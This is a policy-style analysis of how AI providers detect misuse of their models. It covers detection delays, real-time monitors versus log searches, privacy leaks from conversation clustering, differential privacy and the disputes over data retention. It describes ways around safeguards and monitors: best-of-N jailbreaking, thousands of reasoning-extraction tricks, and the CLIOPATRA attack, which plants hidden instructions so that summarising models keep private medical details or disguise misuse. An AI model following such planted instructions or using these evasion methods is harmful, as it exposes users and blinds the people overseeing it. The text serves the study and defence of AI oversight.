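| Campaign against Vietnamese targets | The campaign | Nine months |
| GTG-54002, fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | From near-identical articles on 11 September 2025 to the earliest possible ban | At least 11 weeks |
| GTG-27005, Russian drone-swarm software | From the start in mid-May 2026 to the latest possible ban | At most 15 weeks |
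| GTG-50029, hacktivist | Use of stolen API keys | About a month |
| GTG-50014, data thieves | Use of one stolen API key | About three weeks |
| Bird flu researcher | Exchanges with Claude | Several weeks |
| GTG-15001, dating apps | The period Anthropic measured | At least two weeks |
| GTG-1002, espionage | From detection through the mapping of the operation | Ten days |
| Covert platform for life scientists | From a classifier's block to the bans | Less than a month |

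The table omits the 130 days reported for GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, because the text of Anthropic's report does not contain that figure.

Most of these times measure how long an operation was active, which can differ a lot from how long it went undetected. For example, Alibaba and the operator of the platform for life scientists both continued after Anthropic had started banning their accounts, so Anthropic was already watching during part of their activity.

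The two figures for stolen keys are also hard to interpret because a thief may stop using a key when the provider notices, when the owner cancels it, or when he finds a better one. The three weeks cover only one key, and the data thieves had several, so the figure doesn't measure how long Anthropic took to catch them.

GTG-54002 comes closest to having a detection date. Anthropic says it "detected signs of coordinated inauthentic behavior on September 11, 2025", when the network's sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Most of the network's fake accounts dated from June and July. If analysts noticed the articles the day they appeared, the network had gone undetected for perhaps two or three months, and Anthropic then took at least 11 weeks to disrupt it. But September 11 may only be the day the articles were published, and analysts may have found them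 later. Anthropic describes the disruption as early because the network hadn't yet built a real audience.

Anthropic's response to GTG-1002 is clearer than the delay before detection. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) dates the detection to mid-September 2025. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them, so the first bans may have come well before the ten days ended. Stopping a large operation can therefore take more than a week, even after a correct detection.

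Delays calculated from cases like these would understate the true delay, because an operation that nobody has found has no detection date. Schirmer and colleagues' measure has the same bias. It averages the delay only over harmful outputs that the monitor caught, so a monitor that misses all the hard ones can look fast. The published cases can't be used to correct for this, and Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic gives no broader figures on how much misuse it detects.

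Companies have little reason to publish how long misuse went on before they banned it, because a six-month delay looks bad in the press even if the investigation was good. Martin quotes David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warning that companies will stop sharing such findings unless somebody gives them an incentive or requires them to.

### A simple model of the delay

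Without real delays, a rough model can at least show what they depend on. Suppose a provider hunts for a type of misuse every *H* days, and each hunt has a probability *q* of finding an operation that is under way. Suppose also that after a successful hunt, people need *R* days to review the evidence before they act. Then

mean delay = *H*/2 + *H*(1 − *q*)/*q* + *R*

If an operation starts at a random moment, the first hunt comes *H*/2 days later on average. An average of (1 − *q*)/*q* hunts fail before one succeeds, and each failure adds another *H* days.

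If a company hunts every 14 days, each hunt has a 50% chance of success (*q* = 0.5) and review takes five days, the mean delay is 7 + 14 + 5 = 26 days. If *q* is only 0.25, the middle term grows to 42 and the mean delay to 54 days. These inputs are invented because no company in the published cases says how often it hunts or how often it succeeds.

Hunting twice as often shortens the delay if each hunt is still as likely to succeed. With a hunt every seven days and *q* still at 0.5, the delay drops from 26 days to 15.5. But if rushing halves each hunt's chance of success, the delay rises to 29.5 days, slightly longer than with half as many hunts.

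The model assumes that every hunt has the same chance of success. In practice, some tactics are easy to spot, while the same analysts repeatedly miss others because their hypothesis is wrong. Suppose *q* is 0.9 for half of all operations and 0.1 for the other half. The average *q* is still 0.5, but the mean delay rises to about 76 days because operations in the harder half take 138 days on average. A provider would reduce the mean delay more by varying its hypotheses than by repeating the ones that usually work.

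### How much harm each prevents

How much harm a hunt prevents depends on how long the operation would have lasted, as well as on the mean delay. A 30-day operation may end before a hunt succeeds, in which case the hunt prevents none of the harm. The next table gives the average share of an operation's harm that the model's hunts would prevent. It assumes that harm builds up evenly, that the operation would otherwise have ended after the stated time, and that the bans work.

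| Length of operation | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 34 hours | 0% | 0% |
| Three weeks | 22% | 11% |
| 30 days | 34% | 18% |
| Nine months | 90% | 80% |

A real-time monitor could prevent most of the harm in every row if it recognised the tactic, but otherwise it would prevent none, however long the operation went on. The comparison therefore depends on how often misusers use tactics the monitor wasn't trained to recognise, and the controlled tests can't measure that.

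The table also understates the value of hunting, because it counts one operation at a time. A successful hunt produces a rule that also applies to the next group that uses the tactic. Suppose five groups use it one after another, for 30 days each, and the new rule stops 90% of what later groups do. With *q* at 0.5, hunting prevents about three-quarters of the total harm, compared with a third when only one group uses the tactic. This is the best argument for slow searches, and it depends on groups reusing tactics.

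In the bird flu case, blocking and investigation both worked against the same person. A researcher in a region Anthropic doesn't serve spent several weeks planning experiments to adapt the virus to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this subject, so all the exchanges took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among its weakest models. Anthropic judges that they gave mostly clerical help. Blocking limited the damage from the first day but didn't end the project, which ran to thousands of messages before Anthropic discovered it in May 2026.

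Blocking can also move misuse elsewhere. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that copied Claude's abilities, first tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills. When Fable's safeguards interfered, its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Anthropic can still search the Opus 4.6 logs, but not the other company's.

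### New tactics, false alarms and cost

A real-time monitor has a fair chance of catching a new tactic that combines familiar steps. For example, a break-in run by an AI agent may be organised in a new way but still include stealing passwords, which the Iris probe has encountered many times. The monitor has much less chance when every step is ordinary, as in one Russian procurement operation that Anthropic describes. The buyer asked Claude for price requests, tender documents and supplier lists, and the evasion of trade controls became visible only when somebody read these together with his briefings to his director.

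Real-time blocking and later search both detected activity by a cell in northern Yemen. The cell used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hid what the software was for, and split the work across sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. Investigators looking into suspected weapons development then found the cell and could describe three separate programmes and a rocket test that seems to have failed. Later search is clearly better than real-time blocking at finding new tactics.

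A false alarm from a real-time monitor interrupts an honest customer, while one from a later search takes up a reviewer's time. If a provider handled a million agent sessions a day and the Iris probe flagged 5% of them, automatic blocking would interrupt 50,000 sessions a day. The real rate should be lower, because Alfano and colleagues set that limit on deliberately difficult sessions, but it would have to be far lower before anyone would want to block automatically. Pramod and colleagues allow their monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which is more plausible for sending cases to a reviewer than for cutting people off.

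When a search of stored logs flags a request, a reviewer checks it before anyone acts. A mistaken match therefore reduces the customer's privacy but rarely interrupts their service, so the search can use much looser criteria than a real-time block. This also makes searching better suited to subjects in which the same request can be innocent or dangerous. Anthropic reports that its biology classifier let two projects on venoms and toxins proceed largely unimpeded, as designed. The classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and a stricter one would also have blocked a great deal of drug research.

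A monitor has to check everything, so even small overheads matter. The Iris test showed a loss of only 0.6%, but it needed an extra GPU, which would add 12.5% to the hardware for a model that normally runs on eight. A large text monitor could easily cost more because it runs a second language model on every step. Schirmer and colleagues tried to save money by using the original model's confidence in its own words as the warning signal. In one comparison at the same false-alarm rate, this signal caught about half of the wrong solutions, while a separate checking model caught over 90%.

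The main expense of a hunt is staff time. In the rental-fraud example, reading the remaining conversations took 17 hours, while clustering the whole month's logs would cost under $5,000. A success takes 1/*q* hunts on average, which is two if *q* is 0.5 and four if it is 0.25. A small provider could probably afford a hunt every two weeks, but it might have more trouble finding an analyst whose *q* is as high as 0.25.

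### How hunts and filters improve each other

A hunt finds examples of misuse that the old filters missed, which are what a new filter needs most. Reflection AI's training process could make use of them. It starts from short descriptions of harmful and harmless goals, many based on catalogues such as ATT&CK, so an analyst who has found a new tactic could add a description of it. The automated attacker would then produce hundreds of variations, the judge would label them chunk by chunk, and the company could retrain the probe. Someone would also have to add the tactic to the judge's policy questions. Otherwise the judge might label the new examples harmless, and the probe would be trained to ignore them.

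Anthropic has broadly done this. After the GTG-1002 investigation, it expanded its detection and developed better classifiers. Its 2026 report describes new classifiers for explosives and weapons development, and detectors for the working habits of particular groups. The man with 29 accounts in Bangladesh was one target, because Anthropic expected him to come back.

A look-back then tests the new filter on real traffic, which has two advantages over a benchmark. The number of false alarms is realistic because the harmless conversations are ones that customers actually had. The earliest true hit also shows roughly when the tactic began, if the logs go back that far. Nearly all the published cases lack this date, and a company that does look-backs could use it to calculate its own delays.

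Searching stored conversations is harder with a probe than with a text classifier. A classifier can run on the stored text, but a probe needs activations, which an ordinary log of prompts and answers doesn't contain. The provider therefore has to feed the old conversations through the model again. Alfano and colleagues did this to train their probe, even with sessions that other models had produced. Doing it for months of traffic would take a lot of compute, so a sensible compromise would be to narrow the logs with a fast text search and run the probe on what remains.

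Filters also help analysts who search the logs later, mostly by producing leads, such as the blocked grant application that exposed the platform for life scientists. Blocks can reveal that someone is looking for a gap in the filters. One company trying to copy Claude sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the model's reasoning. Anthropic rejected the vast majority, but some worked, and the company used those in a larger attack. The company could tell from the blocks which tricks to drop, but an analyst could search the log of these requests to see which ones got through.

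Relying on this exchange alone would bring back the bias of searches that start from flagged conversations. Some searches should therefore start from traffic that no filter has flagged, even though most of those searches will find nothing.

### Attacks that finish in hours

The strongest objection to later search is that automated attacks are now too fast for it. Anthropic describes a break-in that went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another actor attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. In the model above, nobody acts until at least five days after an operation begins. Even with daily hunts, each with a 50% chance of finding the operation, and half a day of review, the mean delay would be two days.

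Searching stored logs later comes too late to protect the first victim. Once thieves have copied a customer database, finding them in the logs can't undo the theft. Only real-time blocking, or offline monitoring that reacts within minutes, could have stopped them.

But the three hours covered only one break-in, and the people behind it kept going. Affiliates of the same criminal group used a single stolen API key for about three weeks to compromise a French retail chain and probe an identity platform. A hunt that found the key in the first week could have spared some of the later targets. The attacker who went after thirty AI companies repeated one successful method with small changes, so whoever recognised it at the fifth company could have warned the other twenty-five. Recognising it that early would have required offline monitoring rather than a hunt every two weeks.

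Preparing an attack also takes longer than carrying it out. One member of the criminal group downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. A group in Changsha used AI agents to look for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. When an AI model helps with this work, its logs contain weeks of activity before any break-in.

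Attack methods also outlast individual attacks, as the spread of GTG-1002's methods shows. Free tools such as PentAGI now offer much of the same functionality to anyone. A rule written in the autumn of 2025 would have come too late to protect GTG-1002's victims, but it could have caught imitators for most of a year afterward.

This reply is weaker against attackers who adapt quickly. Anthropic warns that groups like GTG-20006 could in theory evade traditional detections faster than defenders can develop them. A rule that detects constant rebuilding of malware should last longer than most, because the group can't stop rebuilding it without losing its speed.

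Searching the logs after a theft can still reduce some of the harm. The thieves in the 34-hour operation took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which work only until someone cancels them, and the provider's logs may show whose they are. A pathogen or a leaked list of dissidents can't be cancelled, so for harms like those a provider should accept more false alarms from its real-time monitors than it would for advertising spam.

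## Whether logs can be analysed without exposing users

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts, employers and sometimes their crimes. A provider that stores these conversations to look for misuse puts honest users at risk, because a hacker can steal the log, a court can demand it, and an employee can look up an ex-partner. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) gives the example of a published summary that links an email address to a question about anxiety medication, which a scammer or an employer could use. Mehta also expects people who fear exposure to stop asking about domestic violence, immigration or wrongdoing at work.

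Providers can reduce users' exposure by having software read the conversations and show people only the results. This works much better for publishing statistics than for catching a person who misuses the system.

### Clio's four layers

When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, four layers protect users, according to Tamkin and colleagues:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private details.
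2. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that describes each cluster also has instructions to leave out private details.
4. Another model, the auditor, reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.

The auditor scores text from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). The name of a small start-up scores 2. An invitation to visit family in Springfield, Ohio, scores 3, which counts as acceptable because it could apply to thousands of people.

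Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor on a sample of 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2. No cluster description scored below 4.

This is a good result, but it depends on the auditor, which both graded the system and was part of it. In a separate test on 1,237 examples, the auditor was right 98% of the time. However, the researchers had made the unsafe examples by adding invented private details, such as names and addresses, to safe descriptions, and such details are easier to spot than a revealing combination of ordinary facts. The result also comes from only 50 clusters (5,000 conversations at 100 per cluster), and finding no leaks in 50 clusters can't rule out a leak rate of 6%.

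### What changes in a search for misuse

The clean audit covers only research runs. When Anthropic searches for misuse, it switches off the second and fourth layers and lets authorised staff trace results to accounts.

Enforcement needs the weaker privacy settings. A minimum cluster size could remove a cluster produced by a handful of fraudulent accounts, and the auditor would delete a description that named the fraudsters' fake company. The provider also has to know which accounts are in a cluster before it can ban them.

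The two remaining layers are instructions to a model, and they conflict with other instructions in the same prompts. The summarising prompt includes an instruction to omit names and other identifying details, but also one to be specific about potentially harmful conversations. A specific description of an unusual request may be enough to identify the person who made it.

Outside testing has concentrated on research data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes an audit in which a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from clusters that Anthropic was about to publish. The team could not identify any, although it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. The audit did not cover risks from Anthropic's internal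 use of the tool.

### Two tests of published summaries

Mehta's benchmark assumes the weakest kind of attacker, who only reads what a company publishes. It contains 3,000 artificial conversations, about 60% of which include a planted secret such as a made-up email address. Software grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and described each cluster by quoting examples. These descriptions revealed at least one secret from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

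Only 51 of the 1,835 planted secrets leaked, about one for each cluster that leaked any. This is less serious than it sounds, because a summary that quotes users will repeat what they wrote. Clio paraphrases instead of quoting, so the result mainly shows a risk for companies that quote real prompts in their reports.

Mehta then tried a defence that published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and deleted anything resembling an email address, phone number, postcode or planted secret. Leaks fell to zero, and published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The deletion is probably why the remaining clusters did not leak. All 32 contained secrets, and only two of the original 52 clusters with secrets had not leaked, so at least 30 of the 32 would have leaked without the deletion, assuming the clusters were otherwise the same. The deletion rules also had an advantage because they were written with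 knowledge of what the planted secrets looked like.

*CLIOPATRA* tests a more active attacker, an outsider who can open accounts, talk to the model and later read the published cluster descriptions. The attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the target's disease.

The researchers built their own copy of Clio and gave it 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, along with an artificial medical conversation representing the target's. The attacker plants conversations similar enough to the target's to join the same cluster. The cluster then reaches the minimum size, even though the target's conversation is the only one in it that the attacker didn't plant. The planted text also contains hidden instructions for the models to keep the medical details in the cluster's description.

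The researchers repeated this for 100 targets. A model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time. The table shows results for an attacker who always answers and for a cautious one who answers only when a description clearly matches.

| Models running the copy | Always answers: correct | Cautious: targets answered for | Cautious: precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
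| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, but Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude, so the 17% figure for Claude is fairer. The attack also yields answers for fewer targets as the data grows. Against Claude models, a cautious attacker who knew five symptoms got an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000, and 2% (two of the 100 targets) among 100,000.

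The auditor flagged none of the 163 descriptions the researchers showed it, although the attack had extracted a disease from each one. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender were common facts. This is consistent with its instructions, which give a score of 5 to a description of a person's severe suicidal thoughts. The auditor checks whether a stranger could work out who the person is, but this attacker already knows that and is trying to learn more about them.

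### How practical the attack is

Anthropic thinks someone could plant conversations, but that the effort would far outweigh the reward. It announces the sampling period only after a study, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in random sampling and then get past human review.

Sampling makes this attack much harder. Each study in Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers used about 250,000 conversations. If these were drawn from 250 million, one in 1,000 conversations entered the sample. The attacker would then need to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would still have only a one in 1,000 chance of being selected.

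*CLIOPATRA* counters that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors already send huge numbers of conversations. The distillation campaigns support the second point. But planting more conversations doesn't make the target's conversation more likely to be sampled, so Anthropic has the better argument when a study randomly samples general traffic. The attack would be much more practical against a study that included every conversation on a narrow subject.

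Outsiders couldn't use this attack on a search for misuse because they can't read its results. Investigators should still worry about the hidden instructions. In a stealthier version of the attack, the cluster description looked like a request for help with an academic paper. A fraudster could hide similar instructions in their own conversations so that the summaries described something ordinary. Analysts who rely on summaries should compare a sample of them with the original text.

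### Differential privacy

The most promising defence that *CLIOPATRA* tests is *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that results will be almost the same whether or not any one record is included. Software provides this guarantee by adding random noise to the results. If 400 conversations in a log concern bankruptcy, for example, the provider might publish 401 or 398. Removing one conversation would change the true count by only one, and the noise hides that change. The paper leaves open whether companies can use differential privacy effectively at scale.

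Formally, let *D* and *D*′ be two logs that differ by one conversation, *M* the method of analysis and *S* any set of possible results. The method is differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

The left side is the chance of a result in *S* when the conversation is in the log, and the right side limits how far this can exceed the chance without it. Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, call e^*ε* the risk multiplier. Including a conversation can make a bad outcome at most 4% more likely if *ε* is 0.04, and up to 2.7 times as likely if *ε* is 1. The small number *δ* allows for rare failures. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, and no instruction to a model can provide that.

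*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied this to chatbot conversations at Google. The system finds cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means and adds noise to the cluster sizes. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the cluster's description using only the most common keywords. That model never receives a user's words, so hidden instructions in a conversation can't reach it.

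Privacy protection makes the results less detailed. Liu and colleagues measured the share of topics found by an ordinary Clio-like system that also appeared in the private version. This share was 0.907 with no noise, 0.723 at a total *ε* of about 17, and 0.078 at about 5, while the number of clusters fell from roughly 3,700 to 300. They suspect that the noisy clustering leaves out whole types of conversation, but they couldn't tell which.

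Even a weak privacy setting made the *CLIOPATRA* attack less reliable. Against Urania running on Claude models with *ε* at 25, the cautious attacker's precision fell from 100% to 48%. The formal guarantee offers almost no protection at that setting, since e^25 is about 72 billion. With *ε* at 50, the attacker's precision was back up to 65% with Claude models and 100% with Qwen.

Google has since used the method on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses…* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images with a total *ε* of at most 0.04, and nobody read an individual prompt. The analysis still produced about 830 clusters, on subjects such as restaurant menus and floor plans.

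Random sampling probably helps explain how *ε* could be so low. If one conversation in 100 enters the sample, an analysis with an *ε* of 1.6 for the sampled conversations has an *ε* of about 0.04 for the whole log. Such a sample suits a study of popular uses, but if someone is looking for a single dangerous conversation, there is a 99% chance that the sample doesn't include it.

The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each user. For someone with ten conversations in the log, the limit is 10*ε*, so at an *ε* of 1 their risk could be multiplied by up to about 22,000. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users as an open problem.

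### Why a guarantee for everyone also hides a misuser

Suppose a differentially private system with an *ε* of 1 searches for people planning an attack. One account contains a single incriminating conversation, and the system names that account half the time. By the formula (ignoring *δ*), it must name the account at least 18% of the time even if the conversation had never taken place, because 0.5 divided by e is about 0.18. To cut that chance of a false accusation to one in a million, *ε* would have to be at least 13, which is too high to give anyone much privacy.

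Differential privacy requires a system's output to be almost the same whether or not the logs include a particular conversation, but an investigator looking for that conversation needs its presence to change the output noticeably. Better software can't remove this conflict. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls protecting privacy and finding outliers "intrinsically conflicting", and *DPOAD* (2022) describes a paradox that earlier researchers avoided only by weakening the definition of privacy, usually for limited cases.

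Campaigns are easier to see than individuals, because the privacy guarantee weakens as the number of conversations involved grows. A private system could reveal that hundreds of people were asking for the same odd letter to tenants, but it has to suppress small categories. *SHIP*, a newer Google system (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), publishes a category found in the data only if its noisy count passes a threshold. With a noise standard deviation of 10 and a *δ* of one in 100,000, that threshold would be about 44. The rental fraud, with 400 conversations, would pass if they all fell into one category. In a random sample of 500,000 conversations, only about 20 would be from the fraud, and the category would almost certainly be suppressed.

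SHIP partly makes up for this by asking a model to suggest missing categories from its general knowledge. The suggestions may restore rare but familiar subjects, but they are much less likely to include a kind of misuse that nobody has thought of.

*Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* proposes publishing a count of unusual records without identifying them. A provider could let investigators into the identifiable logs only when the count rose sharply. This would reduce routine access, but it wouldn't catch one person acting alone.

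Kearns and colleagues instead divide a population into protected people and targets, and promise privacy only to the protected. Their method searches a social network for targets, starting from a known one. It checks that person's contacts, then adds noise when deciding whom to investigate elsewhere in the network. In simulations on real social networks, it found almost as many targets as a search without noise.

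This approach is closer to what a provider needs, but it protects innocent users only from people who see the outcome, such as a list of banned accounts. The investigator still has all the data and has to examine innocent people to rule them out. The search also has to start from a known target, so it would help more with following up a lead than with a retrospective hunt.

### Who reads the flagged conversations

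Since investigators need access to identifiable data, users' privacy depends on the rules for staff access. According to Tamkin and colleagues, a small number of designated Anthropic employees may read flagged conversations in a secure environment, while other staff see only grouped results. The designated employees may also read the research interviews that Anthropic conducts through Claude if something in them is flagged.

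Someone has to check that staff follow such rules. An access log records which employee opened which conversation, when and why, so an auditor can catch someone who looks up a neighbour. Mehta recommends audit logs and access limits for the summaries too, because summaries can be sensitive even without names. A provider could also publish how many conversations its staff opened each month and how many led to action. If staff opened 10,000 and acted on 50, outsiders would have good reason to ask how staff chose which conversations to open.

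Someone whose conversation is read by mistake loses privacy, and if the provider acts on it, they can also lose their account and their work. Tamkin and colleagues found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there. If a provider banned everyone in a cluster of 400 accounts with one conversation each, it would ban about 12 people by mistake. Anthropic's classifiers have also wrongly flagged ordinary programming questions related to security. For these reasons, Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automatic action based on clusters alone.

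The descriptions can also bias a reviewer. Anthropic warns in its appendix that they sometimes overstate safety problems, partly because the prompt slightly favours clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. If an analyst asks the model what is wrong with each conversation, it will find something wrong with every one. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Reading the conversation before the description would also help reviewers.

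### Whether software exposes less than a human reader

Defenders of these systems reply that the alternative is people reading conversations. The audit figures support them. Someone who read 5,000 random conversations would see private information in about 500 of them, compared with about 75 if they read only the summaries. *CLIOPATRA* doesn't refute this, because it compares Clio with a system that leaks nothing, and reviewers would see far more private information if they read the conversations themselves. Summaries also spare reviewers a lot of distressing material.

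Users used to be protected by how slowly people read. Reading 10 million conversations at two minutes each would take about 333,000 hours, so no provider would attempt it. Software can summarise them all at little cost. Each user gives up less privacy to software than to a human reader, but software examines many more users.

A provider could also use the settings that Anthropic uses to find spammers to list the accounts that criticise a government. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the danger to civil liberties and say that Clio doesn't support analysis by location. Other companies could build a similar tool without that limit.

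Careful summaries also don't protect the log itself. Liu and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers the published results, not the risks of collecting everyone's conversations in one place. A thief who copies the log, or a court that orders its release, gets the original conversations. To reduce that risk, a provider has to store less data or delete it sooner.

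## Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Deleting conversations sooner protects users, but it also destroys evidence that investigators need to find misuse. The *retention window* is the number of days a provider keeps its logs and can search them. It is now often 30 days for business use of the strongest models. Since June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their customers have been arguing over who should hold the data during that time.

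### What each provider keeps

OpenAI stores API prompts, responses and classifier results in what it calls abuse monitoring logs. Under its current terms, it keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

Approved business customers can have OpenAI leave their content out of these logs. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, customers can still use features that store data on their behalf, such as saved conversations. Under Zero Data Retention (ZDR), OpenAI also stops storing responses in its main chat interfaces. OpenAI still collects account details, billing records and usage statistics in both cases. An analyst might notice that a ZDR customer's traffic had tripled overnight, but couldn't see what the requests were about.

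ZDR has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. It can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models. It may then store whatever its classifiers flag and have staff read it, an arrangement it calls Safety Retention and reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks. OpenAI must tell the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair but would warn a dishonest customer.

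| Service | What the provider stores | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, standard terms | Prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API, Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR | No content in the abuse logs, apart from suspected child abuse images | – |
| OpenAI API, Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag | No period given |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Conversations | As long as the customer's administrators choose, plus up to 30 days after deletion |
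| Claude Fable and Mythos, standard business terms | Prompts and outputs | At least 30 days, or up to two years if flagged |
| Other Claude models under ZDR | No prompts or outputs | – |
| Google Vertex AI, standard terms | Prompt logs when a classifier flags suspicious activity | No period given |

The ChatGPT periods come from OpenAI's response to the New York Times, which had demanded its data, and the Google entry comes from *Beyond Training*. The two-year limit for flagged Claude content comes from *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans, so the dispute over business data doesn't affect them.

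Even without ZDR, the logs are incomplete. OpenAI keeps no abuse log for audio transcription, so someone who used the service only to transcribe stolen phone calls would leave no text to search. Customers who want OpenAI to store their data outside the United States must get approval for one of its special retention arrangements, and most of these arrangements keep content out of the ordinary logs. A search of OpenAI's API logs will therefore tend to under-represent business customers in Europe and Asia.

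Who holds the data also depends on who sells the model. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic holds the data when a business buys Claude directly, but Amazon or Google holds it when the business buys through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform. On Microsoft Foundry, a customer with zero data retention (ZDR) has to open a separate Azure subscription to use the newest models. A group that spread its accounts over several sellers would probably be harder to trace, because no single company would have all the records.

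### The June rule and the reaction to it

The dispute began with Anthropic's Mythos-class models. Mythos 5 is available only to approved partners, while Fable 5, which shares the same underlying model, is on general sale with extra safeguards for hacking and biology. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for both, even from customers who had zero data retention (ZDR).

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* justified the rule by pointing to attacks that show up only across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of small rewordings of a prompt until the model complies with one. If a model refuses 99% of the variations, an attacker who tries 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300). A check on single requests would probably miss the one that worked, but 300 near-identical prompts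 in a log are easy to spot. Anthropic's other examples were state espionage and data extortion.

Customers disliked the rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned businesses that the rule overrode zero data retention (ZDR) agreements they had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. A consultant quoted in Forlini's *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (2026) described an "almost allergic reaction" among companies. Banks, hospitals and law firms often owe their clients confidentiality, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that regulated businesses had been unable to adopt the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to expose the puzzles.

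Some of the anger was about trade secrets. Executives told Forlini they feared that AI companies would learn them and become competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they don't train on business customers' data, but companies were still looking at open models they could run themselves. If they switch, the provider no longer gets their logs, so a strict retention rule can reduce what investigators see.

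In August, Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. It still called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Seeing an opportunity, OpenAI promised on 19 August to keep offering ZDR on its most advanced models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP).

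A day later, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas wrote on X that his company was working on something similar, according to The Stack. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened it as a public beta on 23 November.

The 30-day rule remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends it to Fable 5.2, released in November, but lets eligible customers use ZDR for their own internal business applications until EFS is available to them. For those customers, Anthropic has temporarily given up a safeguard it called essential in August. It has limited the risk by choosing who qualifies, and it still runs real-time classifiers on their traffic, though it had said those classifiers were not enough on their own.

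### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's older safety checks for ZDR customers look at each interaction separately. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what these checks can miss. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

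OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that can connect the two:

1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. The prompt and response go into storage. In the ZDR version, the customer controls the storage. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
3. Automated systems read related interactions together and look for patterns.
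4. If they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only a category and a severity level.
5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate the alert in its own records and share some of the content with OpenAI if it wants to appeal or help with an investigation.

OpenAI's current terms also let it impose a version called Private Retention with PSP on specific customers for particular models. Under this version, OpenAI keeps their content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, with no human review unless the law requires it.

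OpenAI's software can read the text even if its staff can't. The DeepLearning.AI article points out that a program has to unlock the text to scan it, wherever the text is stored. Customers therefore have to trust that the program sends out only what OpenAI has promised. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical details were not yet public. OpenAI promised a white paper for September, and its terms now refer to one.

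Hardware can replace some of this trust. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes using confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of the processor, where even the machine's operator can't read its data. Remote attestation lets the customer check which program is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates matter for hunting because every new detection rule changes the program the customer has checked.

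### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

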